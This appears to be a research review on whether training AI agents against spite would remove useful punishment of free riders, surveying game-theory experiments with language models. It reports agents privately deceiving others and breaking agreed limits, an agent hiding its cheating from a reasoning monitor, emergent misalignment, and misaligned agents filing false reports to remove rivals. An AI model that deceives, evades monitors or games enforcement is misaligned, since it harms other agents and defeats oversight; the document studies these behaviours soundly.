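Models that rarely punish in repeated games still describe punishment as common. In *Beyond Right and Wrong*, Rai, Kuang and colleagues (2026) collected 450 short accounts of people breaking everyday norms, such as a colleague taking credit for someone else's work. They asked 871 people how family and friends, acquaintances and strangers would and should react to each one. They then put the same questions to six models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Opus.

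People expected observers to intervene less when the offender was less familiar to them. "Do nothing" made up 22 percent of the reactions they predicted from family and close friends, 38 percent from acquaintances and 60 percent from strangers. The models predicted more gossip and confrontation than people did. Three smaller models with publicly available parameters overstated gossip among acquaintances by up to 66 percent, while the three large commercial models came closer to people's answers about strangers. When Rai and colleagues asked how observers should react, the models shifted from gossip to telling the offender off, while people still favoured restraint.

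The human answers are predictions, and people tend to overestimate how harshly others will react, so the models may be even further from real behaviour than they are from these answers. Rai and colleagues suggest that internet writing contains more outrage than everyday life does, and that developers may also reward models for clearly condemning bad behaviour. They tested only models already trained to follow instructions, so they could not tell which stage of training produced the bias.

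A model loses nothing by predicting that an acquaintance will gossip, and the prediction does not commit it to doing anything, so a developer could not use a test like this to find out whether an agent will enforce a norm. Training against the bias could also be dangerous, because a model could learn to describe people as more tolerant without changing how it treats free riders, or the reverse.

*Internal vs. External* (2026) found another gap between what models say about rules and what they do. In 30 runs across three simulated environments, agents discussed what rules their group should have. They often wrote about penalties, but they always left these to an overseer or the simulation itself and never proposed that members give up some of their own payoff to punish each other. A search program that tried many sets of rules and kept the most successful did produce a rule for punishment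 between members. The agents' preference for central enforcement might be sensible, since it avoids the second-order free-rider problem, but it leaves a group unable to enforce its rules where no overseer exists.

### What happens when a free rider joins

Most of these experiments grouped copies of one model, so they provide little evidence about exploitation. Li and Shirado also mixed GPT-4o and o1 in groups of four that played a public goods game for ten rounds. The agents could not punish, and their instructions did not give the number of rounds.

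At the start, GPT-4o contributed in about 95 percent of cases and o1 in about 20 percent. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by free riding on its contributions. GPT-4o then contributed less and less, and its contributions fell faster in groups with more o1 agents. In groups with two agents of each model, fewer than half of the agents were contributing by the end. o1 could therefore exploit GPT-4o only for a while, but GPT-4o's only defence was to contribute less, which also hurt the other GPT-4o agent. Free riding did not benefit o1 in the long run either. Groups of only GPT-4o agents earned an average of 3,932 points, while groups of only o1 agents earned 740.

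In *Social Priors* (2026), five agents running on versions of the model Qwen3-32B drew on a shared resource that could run out. The agents could talk and make agreements, but cooperation still broke down when the researchers replaced one of five ordinary agents with one they had trained to be antisocial. In every run, the antisocial agent privately planned to mislead the others. It usually took more than the limit it had publicly agreed to, and it sometimes prepared excuses before the others caught it.

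People may also free ride on AI agents. In nine experiments that Karpus and colleagues published in 2021, participants expected an AI partner to be as cooperative as a human one, but they exploited the AI more. They did so because they felt less obliged to return its cooperation, not because they distrusted it. A gentle agent that works for the public may therefore meet more free riders than a gentle person would. The experiments do not show whether people would treat an AI partner better if they knew it would punish them.

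None of these studies removed the punishers from a group of language models that was already cooperating, which would be the most direct test of the concern. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) came close. Its agents fish from a shared stock and can pay to punish others who take too much. In a version where the agents followed simple programmed rules instead of using language models, the researchers switched punishment off after 15 rounds. Cooperation then declined rapidly and the stock ran down faster. With language models, the researchers left punishment in place and removed the agents' ability to learn from one another and to vote on a common norm. Groups without learning or voting survived for 16 rounds on average, compared with 21 across all conditions. Among groups that began with selfish instructions,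 those that could vote but not learn from one another kept the stock going for 38 rounds. A clear shared rule thus seems to help language models cooperate, but the experiment does not show how much of that depends on punishing those who break it.

### Enforcement, spite or neither

Researchers can also give models the tests that distinguish types of human punishers, though a model's choices may be less consistent across games than a person's.

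One way to test whether a punisher is enforcing a norm is to see whether it behaves well in other roles. GPT-4o resembles a norm enforcer in Li and Shirado's games, since it contributed to the pot and punished for strangers. DeepSeek-R1 doesn't, because it never contributed in the public goods game and never cooperated in a prisoner's dilemma, yet it punished selfish treatment of a stranger in all 100 trials. A person who did this might be a hypocrite or a competitor looking for an excuse to hurt someone. DeepSeek-V3 is even harder to classify. It cooperated in only 3 of 100 prisoner's dilemmas, punished selfishness towards a stranger in 95 of 100 trials, and gave away almost exactly half of its money when it could have kept everything. No single human motive predicts all three results. Each game may simply prompt the response that people most often describe when writing about games of that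 kind.

Another test is whether the agent still punishes in secret. In *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement*, Cross, Haber and Yamins (2025) had GPT-4o watch someone keep all of 10 dollars that he could have shared. It could then pay 2 dollars to take 6 from him. With no further instructions, it always did. The researchers then gave the agents different backgrounds and personalities to imitate the variety among people. Of these agents, 64.8 percent punished when their next partner would hear about it, and 48.9 percent did when nobody would. Those that had punished were also more trustworthy, returning on average 55 percent of the money someone later entrusted to them, compared with 45 percent for those that had not.

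Cross and colleagues infer that about half of the agents had an intrinsic motive to enforce fairness, but a wish to see the selfish player suffer would fit the secret punishments just as well. It is also unclear whether the motive belongs to GPT-4o or to the character it was playing. The researchers asked each agent to describe how its character weighed fairness against profit, then included the answer in the instructions for its decision. The results may therefore reflect how GPT-4o imagines fair and selfish people more than what it does when it acts for itself. A few lines of background cut the punishment rate from 100 percent to about half, which suggests that whatever produces the punishment is easy to override, even without retraining.

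The Qwen agents that punished generous contributors are the best candidates for spite, but they more plausibly misunderstood the task. The instructions asked them to assign points or deductions to each member, and a small model may give the largest number to the member who seems to deserve the most. The agents were not taking revenge, since the correlation between the punishment an agent received in one round and the punishment it gave in the next was between −0.13 and 0.12 at every model size. In two of the three sizes that punished generosity, the pattern was also present in the first round, before anyone had been punished. Nor were the agents levelling earnings, because the highest contributor in a public goods game always has the least money at that stage. An agent trying to get ahead would also have no special reason to punish someone already behind. The largest Qwen model did aim its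 punishment at low contributors, but the trend across sizes is too irregular to show that understanding improves with size.

Current evidence suggests that most punishment by language models is neither spiteful nor reliable at enforcing norms. In a single encounter with an obvious offender, many models punish as a norm enforcer would, and they punish on behalf of strangers more readily than a vengeful agent would be expected to. In lasting groups, the same models more often reward others, give less or do nothing, and when they do punish, the other members seldom behave better. Training one of these models against spite would therefore probably remove little that currently protects a group. The loss would be more serious if the model's punishment worked, which a developer can only find out by testing the model among free riders before the training starts. Most of the models named here date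 from 2024 and 2025, so their results cannot replace that test on a current model.

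## Training against spite and keeping punishment

Before removing spite, a developer needs to know how an agent might acquire it. Macé and colleagues describe four routes.

- **Commitment.** Other agents give way more often to an agent that they expect to fight at any cost. Training that rewards the agent for getting its way then also rewards the spite that makes it stubborn.
- **Direct reward.** If a developer keeps whichever agent in a group scores highest, an agent can win by lowering the others' scores.
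- **Imitation.** An agent may learn from people who retaliate even when it does them no good.
- **Faulty generalisation.** Agents may learn to cooperate because each would punish a single defection forever. Since nobody defects, they never carry out the threat, and training never corrects its harshness. A plain wish to hurt offenders may also be simpler to learn than a habit of weighing what each punishment achieves.

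The proposed remedies follow from these routes and would affect norm-enforcing punishment differently. Selecting agents on absolute performance instead of rank could even encourage it. When a contributor gives up points to punish a free rider who then starts contributing, the punisher gains in later rounds but still scores below the contributors who didn't punish. A developer who keeps only the top scorer in each group would therefore discard the punisher. Training each agent to raise its own total would instead give it a reason to punish.

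Filtering the training data is riskier, because a filter for retaliation will also remove examples of people punishing free riders for good reasons. Rewarding agents for benefiting others raises their general kindness, and in the simple reciprocity model enough kindness stops punishment altogether. Macé and colleagues also suggest searching for situations that provoke conflict and penalising the spiteful acts that result. The effect on punishment depends entirely on which acts the developer counts as spiteful.

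They still want agents to sometimes punish uncooperative behaviour, so they call for tests to distinguish such punishment from spite, perhaps by examining the reasoning behind it.

### Whether others would take advantage

Macé and colleagues consider reducing spite "moderately more likely to be net-positive than net-negative". Their main concern is that competitors will offer an AI system worse deals if they believe it is less spiteful. They expect this effect to be small, because competitors may not know what shaped the system's preferences or may have already committed to a strategy. They also expect their remedies to matter most when alignment has failed and the system has goals its developers never intended, and in that case they are not worried about the system getting a worse deal.

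This estimate is a judgement not based on data, and it suits a single negotiation better than a lasting group. A free rider doesn't need to know an agent's preferences, because he can keep his tokens for one round and see whether anyone punishes him. If someone spends 5 tokens to punish him, he earns 29 instead of 32. If nobody does, he earns 44. He therefore risks 3 tokens to gain 12. If ten rounds remain and the others would go on contributing, the test is worthwhile if he sees at least a 2.5 percent chance that nobody will punish him. The test is even safer when the agents are software, since anyone with access to the same model can try it on a private copy first.

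The estimate is also hard to reconcile with the commitment route. Spite can work as a commitment only if other agents respond to it, and agents that do should eventually respond when it is gone. The estimate and the commitment route could both be right if an agent's training partners had thousands of rounds to adapt and the agents it met later had only a few. But then the estimate would not hold for agents that work together for a long time.

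Evidence from human bargaining partly supports the Center. In an experiment by Sinaceur and Tiedens, which *Personality engineering with AI agents* (2026) summarises, negotiators who expressed anger won concessions only from counterparts with poor alternatives. An agent that stopped showing anger would thus lose little among partners who can easily go elsewhere, but more in a group that nobody can leave.

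The risk of exploitation may well be small for the advanced, misaligned systems that the Center has in mind, but a developer of ordinary agents in lasting groups should assume that free riders will find out that the agents won't punish them.

### Three training targets

A developer could penalise all costly harm, penalise only harm to those who complied with the norm, or reward the agent's reasons and character.

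#### Penalising all costly harm

This is the simplest target, since the developer only has to detect that one agent gave up tokens to make another worse off. Training against it need not end all punishment. Suppose training leaves the agent with an aversion worth half a token for every token it takes from someone. Punishing a free rider costs the agent 5 tokens and takes 15 from the free rider, so the agent now counts punishing as a loss of 12.5 tokens. An instrumental agent that gains 8 tokens in each later round will still punish if it expects at least two more rounds. If the group might end at any time, the agent will punish only when the chance of another round is above 61 percent, compared with 38 percent before training. A retributive agent that valued each token of the free rider's loss at half a token would stop punishing, because the aversion cancels the value it placed on that loss.

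A moderate penalty could therefore remove more retribution than deterrence, but only in an agent that foresees the later rounds. The agents in the Harvest game could not foresee them, so they would probably have stopped punishing under such a penalty.

Baum, Binkytė and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rewarded for Not Getting Caught* that a reward can teach a norm only as a penalty to weigh against other gains, so an agent will break the norm if it gains enough by doing so. If the value of deterrence can outweigh the penalty on harm and lead an agent to punish wrongdoers, the profit from ruining an honest competitor can outweigh that penalty too.

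#### Penalising harm to those who complied

Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) ran the closest test of a conditional target in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*. They fine-tuned Gemma 2, a small language model with 2 billion parameters, on a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each player got 3 points if both cooperated and 1 if both defected, while a lone defector got 4 and the other player got 0. One version of the model lost 3 points for defecting on a player who had cooperated in the previous round, and its reward depended on nothing else. A second version received both players' total points, a third, selfish version received only its own, and a fourth received its own minus the same penalty.

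The table shows what each reward is worth per round against someone who always makes the same move.

| Reward | Cooperate with a cooperator | Defect on a cooperator | Cooperate with a defector | Defect on a defector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own points | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Rule only | 0 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| Total points of both | 6 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Own points and rule | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The reward for total welfare gives the model 2 points a round for letting a defector exploit it, because the defector gains more than the model loses. When Tennant and colleagues tested the model trained on this reward against an opponent that moved at random, it cooperated almost every time, whatever the opponent had just done. The model trained on the rule almost never defected after the opponent cooperated, and mostly defected after the opponent defected.

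Under their payoffs, a model that always cooperated with a persistent defector would get nothing over five rounds, while the defector would get 20 points. If the model cooperated once and then defected, it would get 4 and the defector would get 8. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) similarly describes earlier studies in which ethical constraints encouraged cooperation but could leave models more open to exploitation by selfish agents.

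The rule is the better of the two moral rewards for an agent that will meet defectors, but it gives the model no reason to defend itself, since both moves earn nothing after the opponent defects. Tennant and colleagues trained the model against an opponent who copied its previous move, and it came to prefer cooperation in general, although the reward did not require that. More such training might gradually remove its habit of retaliating without lowering its reward. Adding the model's own points to the rule would correct this, because defecting against a defector would then earn 1 point more than cooperating. Models trained on the combined reward learned not to defect against cooperators, but in later tests they followed the rule less well than the model trained on the rule alone.

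The same method also changed models that had already learned to act selfishly. Models trained on selfish rewards for the first half of training and a moral reward for the second half behaved in the tests much like models trained only on the moral reward. This is encouraging for a developer who discovers spite in a finished agent.

These results don't measure costly punishment. Defecting on a defector raises the model's own score from 0 to 1, so any selfish player would do it in self-defence. The models' learning was also rather shallow. When the researchers swapped the meanings of the two move labels used in training, the selfish model looked cooperative and the moral ones looked worse, because each model kept choosing the label it had learned to choose. *MoralReason* (2025) objects that the test games were too similar to the training game to show that the models had learned a general principle.

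A conditional penalty also sets no limit on how much an agent may hurt someone who broke the norm. It leaves retribution in place, so the agent remains spiteful by the Center's definition. The agent also has to know who complied, which gives others a reason to deceive it. Ye and Steinhardt (2026) found in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* that misaligned agents exploit simple enforcement mechanisms to gain an advantage.

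A developer could limit the severity of punishment by calculating the right response in advance. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) used a similar method for cooperation, working out the best choices in a sequential prisoner's dilemma under a selfish and a moral utility function, then fine-tuning GPT-4o on those choices. A utility function that valued punishment only for its effects would produce examples in which the agent spends 5 tokens to punish a free rider in a lasting group, but never 10. Nobody seems to have tried this for punishment.

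#### Rewarding reasons or character

Whether a punishment is spiteful depends on its motive, so a developer might prefer to base rewards on the motive. *MoralReason* takes a step in this direction by training models on the reasoning that leads to a moral decision as well as on the decision. A developer could apply this to punishment by rewarding a fine if the agent wrote that it wanted to protect the group, and penalising the same fine if the agent wrote that the free rider deserved to suffer.

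The agent may just learn which explanation earns the reward. Baum and colleagues point out that training shapes written reasoning as it does other behaviour. They cite an agent that was trained against a monitor of its reasoning and kept cheating at its tasks, but stopped revealing the cheating in its reasoning. People don't reliably report their own motives either, as the men who punished in secret in Crockett, Özdemir and Fehr's experiment showed.

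A developer who trains an agent's general character doesn't have to judge each explanation, but must then trust that a gentle character will still be ready to punish.

### Motives that look alike in training

Rewarding a motive is difficult partly because of the examples a developer is likely to use. Suppose that in every training episode, the agent punishes a real free rider, who then contributes. An instrumental agent punishes him to get him to contribute, while a retributive agent does it to make him lose tokens. Both spend 5 tokens and receive the same reward, so the reward gives no basis for favoring either agent. Statisticians call this an identification problem, because different explanations fit the data equally well and more data of the same kind will not separate them.

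The motives can be separated only in episodes where they lead to different choices. Three conditions need to vary: whether the target broke the norm, whether punishment can deter anyone, and whether punishing improves the punisher's position relative to the target, as it does when spending 1 token removes 3 from the target but not when it removes only 1. The table shows which agents would punish if each had a single motive. A competitive agent punishes to improve its relative position, and a generally spiteful agent punishes to harm the target, whoever it is.

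| Target | Deterrence possible | Punisher gains on target | Instrumental | Retributive | Competitive | Generally spiteful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violator | Yes | Yes | Punishes | Punishes | Punishes | Punishes |
| Violator | Yes | No | Punishes | Punishes | – | Punishes |
| Violator | No | Yes | – | Punishes | Punishes | Punishes |
| Violator | No | No | – | Punishes | – | Punishes |
| Cooperator | Yes | Yes | – | – | Punishes | Punishes |
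| Cooperator | Yes | No | – | – | – | Punishes |
| Cooperator | No | Yes | – | – | Punishes | Punishes |
| Cooperator | No | No | – | – | – | Punishes |

All four agents punish in the top row, so a developer can't use episodes of that kind to tell why an agent punishes. Episodes with harmless cooperators reveal general spite, and also competition if the punisher loses less than the target. Retribution shows only when the violator can't be deterred.

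When spending 1 token removes only 1 from the target, a retributive agent punishes only if it wants the target's loss more than it wants to keep its own token. The game must still let an instrumental agent gain from punishing. The ordinary four-player game does not, because deterring a free rider at this rate takes more than 12 tokens and a player can spend only 10 on punishing any one target. An instrumental agent might also harm cooperators, for example to scare them out of punishing, so the cooperator rows assume an agent that punishes only to enforce the norm.

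The last round of a game is a poor example of a situation without deterrence, because an agent that punishes as a policy to deter free riding would punish there too. Penalising it for that would teach it to leave free riders unpunished in the last round. A developer who wants to penalise retribution would do better to use episodes in which the target did not know punishment was possible and will never discover it, like the secret punishments in Crockett, Özdemir and Fehr's experiment.

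An agent that follows a fixed rule, or one that receives a bonus for agreeing with the group's sanctions, would punish in the same four rows as a retributive agent without wanting to hurt anyone. A developer can help tell them apart by offering a choice between a fine just large enough to deter and a much heavier one that costs the agent the same to impose. A retributive agent has a reason to prefer the heavier fine, and a rule-follower doesn't. This test can be run even in the top row, but it won't identify a retributive agent that is satisfied with a proportionate fine.

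Real models would rarely match one column exactly, so a developer would compare how often they punish in each row before and after training. The developer should also vary the word used for the sanction. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, models of some sizes contributed most when the instructions called it a "punishment" rather than a "deduction", "fee" or "points".

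Baum and colleagues raise a doubt about every norm taught by reward, and it would remain even after a perfect score. Training penalises an agent only for violations that somebody notices, so it treats an agent that always complies the same as one that complies only where it would be caught. A model that recognised a secret-punishment test as a test could pass it and still be vengeful elsewhere.

### Whether traits change together

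Even if a developer perfectly separates spite from norm-enforcing punishment in the training examples, training against spite might still remove the punishment if the model's traits are connected internally. The best-known evidence for such connections is emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow bad habit makes it behave badly in general. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) recounts how Betley and colleagues discovered this when they fine-tuned language models to write insecure code and the models gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code.

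The leading explanation is that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character from human writing, and later training selects among them. Insecure code fits a malicious character better than a helpful one, so training on it strengthens everything else that such a character would do. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) looked for these characters inside four models in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. They found that the harmful training had strengthened internal features (patterns of activity that correspond to recognisable themes) related to sarcasm, deception and manipulation. When they artificially strengthened a single feature in a well-behaved model, up to 62 percent of its answers became misaligned. Adjusting a feature in a misaligned model brought it back almost to normal.

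Since a single feature can move behaviour in both directions, training against spite could plausibly make a model gentler in situations the training never covered. Whether it would also stop punishing has to be inferred separately. Vetter and colleagues traced the features to stories about villains and domination, and a judge or referee who fines an offender is a different kind of character. But fiction also has many avengers, whose justice is hard to separate from their cruelty.

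Their study is also relevant to the Center's proposal to filter data. Fine-tuning on the villain stories did not reliably make models misaligned, but fine-tuning on synthetic questions and answers based on those stories did. When fine-tuning, developers should probably worry more about vengeful answers in example conversations than about vengeful characters in ordinary prose.

The most worrying result for punishment comes from *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026), which identifies a group of internal directions that harmful fine-tuning drew on. Removing these directions throughout training cut misaligned answers from 27.7 percent to zero, while removing the same number of random directions had no effect. But removing the identified directions also eliminated the narrow behaviour that the fine-tuning was meant to teach. If punishing free riders depends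 on the same directions as malice, suppressing malice this way could eliminate punishment too. The result comes from one model with 14 billion parameters, and the behaviour it lost was harmful, so the finding may not generalise to useful behaviour such as norm enforcement.

*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that harmful fine-tuning damages a model's ability to keep its characters apart. If training against spite caused the same damage, an agent might become worse at telling when to be forgiving and when to be firm, even if spite and the motive to enforce norms were separate before training.

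Spite seems to occur alongside other bad traits. *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment* (Lulla, Collins and colleagues, 2026) describes fine-tuning models on questionnaires for narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism. As few as 36 questionnaire items changed the models' behavior in other tasks, in ways that resembled people with those traits. In the same researchers' study of 318 people, pleasure at other people's suffering, which is close to spite, connected the three traits. Removing that pleasure from a model might also reduce deceit and callousness, a benefit that the argument about punishment leaves out. None of the tasks involved punishing someone who had broken a norm.

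#### Persona vectors

A developer can check for a connection between spite and norm-enforcing punishment before training. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes persona vectors, which represent a trait as a direction in a model's internal activity. Researchers find a vector by averaging the activity when the model displays the trait and when it does not, then subtracting the second average from the first. Subtracting the vector from the activity while the model is running suppresses the trait, and measuring activity along the vector shows whether training is strengthening the trait.

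For punishment, a developer could extract one vector for malice and another for enforcing norms fairly. The cosine of the angle between them measures their overlap, and is 0 for unrelated directions and 1 for identical ones. With a cosine of 0.5, subtracting the malice vector would also move the model away from norm enforcement, by half as much as it moves the model away from malice. The method requires examples of enforcement without malice, so the developer faces the identification problem again when choosing them.

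#### Side effects of warmth

Training a model to be warm is closer to training it against spite. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, fine-tuned five models on conversations whose answers they had rewritten to sound warmer. The warm models gave wrong answers 7.4 percentage points more often than the originals on average, and 11 points more often when the user had stated a false belief. Three models trained on cold, direct versions of the same conversations did about as well as before or better, which suggests that warmth itself caused the errors.

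Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) dispute this in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*. They fine-tuned three smaller models on similar conversations without changing the tone, and these models often lost as much accuracy as the warm ones. They attribute the loss to the mismatch between casual conversations and factual tests. The two controls may have produced different results partly because small models forget more easily during fine-tuning.

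Shi and colleagues then used training examples that matched the tests. In one version, every answer was warm. In the other, answers were warm for emotional support, firm when a user pressed for agreement, and direct for mathematics. They measured the following honesty scores on 125 questions that test whether a model stands by its beliefs under pressure.

| Model | Before training | Warm everywhere | Tone suited to the task |
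|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.42 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.51 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.62 |

Uniform warmth did worse than a suitable tone in all three models, so warmth seems to affect firmness under pressure even if it doesn't explain the loss of general accuracy. Correcting a user differs from giving up some of its own payoff to punish a free rider, but both require an agent to displease someone. By analogy, training an agent to be gentle with everyone is more likely to weaken punishment than training it to be gentle only with those who cooperate.

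Evidence on how warm models handle harmful requests also conflicts. Ibrahim and colleagues found that warm models refused these requests about as often as the original models. Cheung and Yang (2026) found in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* that warmth made models easier to manipulate into harmful answers. To counter this, they trained models on conversations in which the user is disagreeable and the model stays warm while calming things down. The equivalent for punishment would be examples in which an agent fines a free rider without hostility and resumes cooperating once the free rider contributes.

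### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have trained spite out of a language model and then measured whether the model still enforced norms. Of the nearest studies, *Outraged AI* and *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* measured punishment in models that had not been trained against spite. Tennant and colleagues changed a model's motives but did not let it give up some of its own payoff to punish anyone.

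Such an experiment would not be hard to run. Researchers would start with a model that reliably punishes free riders, then train one copy against all costly harm and another only against harm to cooperators. As the dispute over warmth shows, they would also need a third copy trained on the same games without any penalty for harm, to separate the effect of the penalty from that of fine-tuning. Each copy would face the eight situations in the table, to show which motives the training had removed. It would then play a long public goods game with a persistent free rider, to show whether the group could keep cooperating without those motives.

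## Enforcement by institutions instead of individual punishers

A group of AI agents can enforce norms without any agent wanting to punish if an institution imposes the penalties. *Institutional AI* (2026) proposes that developers publish a list of rules and penalties, and that a program check the agents' behavior against the list and apply the penalties. The program uses only observable behavior, so the same rules can govern very different agents, including ones trained against spite. Another paper, also titled *Institutional AI* (2026), applies the idea to agents that might collude by dividing up a simulated market. Its system records every sanction in a permanent log.

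If institutional enforcement works, premise 4 fails, because institutions give a gentle agent the protection it cannot provide for itself. But someone has to detect offences and pay for the enforcement. *Governance by Design* (2026), a plan for institutions to govern AI agents across the internet, lists underfunded governing bodies and a lack of enforcement staff among the problems it tries to solve.

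### Paying for punishment in advance

In pool punishment, members pay into a fund before they know whether anyone will free ride, much as taxpayers pay for a police force. If each player in the four-player game must pay 1.67 tokens a round, someone who neither pays nor contributes saves 13.67 tokens. The other three have paid in 5 tokens, which is enough to take 15 from him, so free riding leaves him worse off. If everyone complies, each player ends with 30.33 tokens instead of 32, because they pay into the fund even when there is nobody to punish. Individual punishers spend nothing in such a round.

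This arrangement fails if even one contributor doesn't pay. The other two then provide only 3.33 tokens, which can take just 10 from a free rider, so he comes out ahead. Each contributor would also rather keep her 1.67 tokens, so the second-order free-rider problem returns.

The fund makes that problem easier to solve, however, because a member who hasn't paid into it is visible in every round. With individual punishers, when nobody free rides, a contributor who would never punish looks just like one who would. Not paying into the fund saves a member 1.67 tokens, so a fine of 2 tokens is enough to deter it, and the fine uses up only 0.67 tokens of the fund.

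*Social learning promotes institutions for governing the commons* (Sigmund, De Silva and colleagues, 2010) compares pool punishment with punishment by individuals in an evolutionary model. As in Hauert and colleagues' model, players can join a venture or stay out for a safe income, and they copy whoever earns more. The table shows the long-run frequency of each type in a population of 100 when players very rarely experiment.

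| Who punishes | Are contributors who don't support punishment fined? | Punishers | Other contributors | Free riders | Abstainers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fund | No | 14% | 29% | 29% | 29% |
| A fund | Yes | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Individuals | Yes or no | 94% | 2% | 2% | 2% |

When individual punishers compete with a punishment fund, the fund wins if it fines people who don't pay into it, and individual punishers win if those people go unpunished. Everyone earns less when the fund wins. In the paper's main example, each member of a fully cooperative group earns 2 without a fund and 1.3 with one, compared with 1 for staying out. Sigmund and colleagues describe this as trading efficiency for stability.

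The players in this model don't want to harm anyone or care about fairness. They support the fund because those who don't support it earn less, and an agent trained against spite would have the same reason to pay. But as in Hauert and colleagues' model, free riders take over if everyone has to take part in the venture. The model also doesn't explain how a group sets up its fund or who keeps the enforcers honest.

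People seem willing to pay for a punishment pool. Traulsen, Röhl and Milinski (2012), in *An economic experiment reveals that humans prefer pool punishment*, let participants choose between pool and individual punishment. When contributors who didn't punish could also be punished, most participants chose the pool, although they had to pay for it even when nobody free rode. Ozono, Kamijo and Shimizu (2017), in *Punishing second-order free riders before first-order free riders*, hypothesised that a fund works better if it punishes people who don't pay into it before it punishes free riders, because it then collects enough to punish both.

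#### How a fund gets started

In a very large population, the first few people to pay into a punishment fund face free riders almost everywhere and earn less than everyone else. Sasaki, Uchida and Chen (2015), in *Voluntary rewards mediate the evolution of pool punishment for maintaining public goods*, show that the fund then never becomes established, even if people are free to stay out. They solve this by starting with a reward fund. Some contributors pay into it, and an outside source adds money, as in a matched charity appeal. Everyone who contributed to the common project receives a share, and those who also pay for punishment get a bonus.

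Rewards can spread among free riders because they make contributing worthwhile. The rewards then give the first people who pay into the punishment fund a reason to do so. These people earn more than those who fund the rewards and gradually replace them, so the reward fund disappears. Fines on free riders, and on contributors who pay into neither fund, then sustain cooperation.

Without the punishment fund, cooperation doesn't last. Contributors who pay nothing into the reward fund still collect from it, so they displace those who do pay. Free riders then displace these non-paying contributors, and the cycle repeats. A company that runs a platform for AI agents can avoid the problem of starting a fund by charging every agent an entry fee, but it still has to keep out agents that don't pay.

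### Choosing a group with sanctions

In 2006, Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach ran the experiment that Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues later adapted for language models. In each of 30 rounds, 12 people chose between a group with rewards and punishments and one without. According to the abstract that Giberson (2006) quotes, people were averse to the sanctions at first, but everyone gradually moved to the group that had them.

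In *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited* (2023), Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,008 people in seven European cities. The result met all their criteria for a successful replication in five cities, but not in Oxford or Warsaw. The table gives last-round figures for the original experiment and four of the cities. Under the rules, members would earn an average of 40 tokens plus 0.6 times their average contribution without any punishment. The last column shows how far their actual earnings fell short of that.

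| Experiment | Chose sanctions | Contribution with sanctions | Earnings with sanctions | Earnings without | Loss from punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93% | 19.3 | 51.4 | 41.9 | 0.2 |
| Zurich | 97% | 19.8 | 50.1 | 41.2 | 1.8 |
| Valencia | 92% | 10.7 | 45.3 | 40.8 | 1.1 |
| Warsaw | 83% | 18.0 | 45.8 | 41.4 | 5.0 |
| Oxford | 64% | 14.4 | 42.6 | 41.3 | 6.0 |

Sanctions raised contributions everywhere, but in Warsaw and Oxford, members still destroyed so much through punishment in the last round that they earned little more than people in the other group.

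The researchers call the group with sanctions an institution, but its members did the punishing themselves and paid for it individually. The experiment shows that people will join a group in which others may punish them, but not that such a group can manage without individual punishers. Someone can join for the protection and leave the punishing to the rest, as the GPT-4o agents did in the version with language models.

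### Reporting offenders

An enforcer with enough money still has to find out who broke the rules. Inspecting everything every agent does would be expensive on a large platform, so Ye and Steinhardt let agents report one another in three simulations of 15 rounds each. In the first, agents advertise products on social media and compete for the votes of 64 simulated users. In the second, two chatbots answer the same request and simulated users pick the better answer. In the third, agents catch fish in a shared lake, and the fishery closes permanently if they take too many.

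Each simulation had rules, such as a ban on deceptive advertising, and half of the agents were misaligned. Ye and Steinhardt made some of these agents by fine-tuning a model on bad advice and insecure code, which caused emergent misalignment. They made others by instructing a model to win at all costs, sometimes adding a hint or an explicit instruction to misuse the reports.

At first, any report removed its target from the simulation, and the target earned nothing from then on. The fine-tuned agents used reports to get rid of competitors. One wrote that it would report another agent because they sold similar products. In the advertising and chatbot simulations, where an agent gains when any rival is removed, good agents disappeared nearly as fast as bad ones. In the fishery, the fine-tuned agents mostly reported real offenders, because overfishing left them with fewer fish. Agents instructed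 to win at all costs made more false reports, which removed most of the fishing agents within three rounds.

#### Making false reports expensive

The simplest remedy is to have a small language model check each report and to remove the reported agent only if the check confirms a violation. But an agent whose report fails the check can file another in the next round, and every check uses computing time. Removing agents whose reports fail would stop the repeated reports, but it would also remove honest agents who made a mistake.

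Ye and Steinhardt's alternative is to give each agent a reliability score, based on its *v* confirmed and *f* rejected reports:

reliability = (2 + *v*)/(3 + *v* + *f*).

A new agent starts with a reliability of 0.67. When it reports someone, its reliability is added to the target's suspicion score, and the small model checks the target only if that score reaches 0.67. A new agent can therefore trigger a check by itself. After one rejected report, its reliability falls to 0.5, so it needs support from somebody else to trigger a check.

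An agent can get round this by filing two true reports for every false one, which keeps its reliability at 0.67. The final version closes this gap with escalating penalties, replacing *f* with 3 × (1 + 2 + … + *f*). One rejected report then lowers a new agent's reliability to 0.33, and two lower it to 0.17. The agent needs 6 true reports to make up for one false report, 18 for two and 36 for three.

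The table shows how well each method singled out violators when the misaligned agents were fine-tuned. Removing agents at random would score 1.

| Method | Advertising | Chatbots | Fishery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove everyone reported | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 |
| Check every report | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 |
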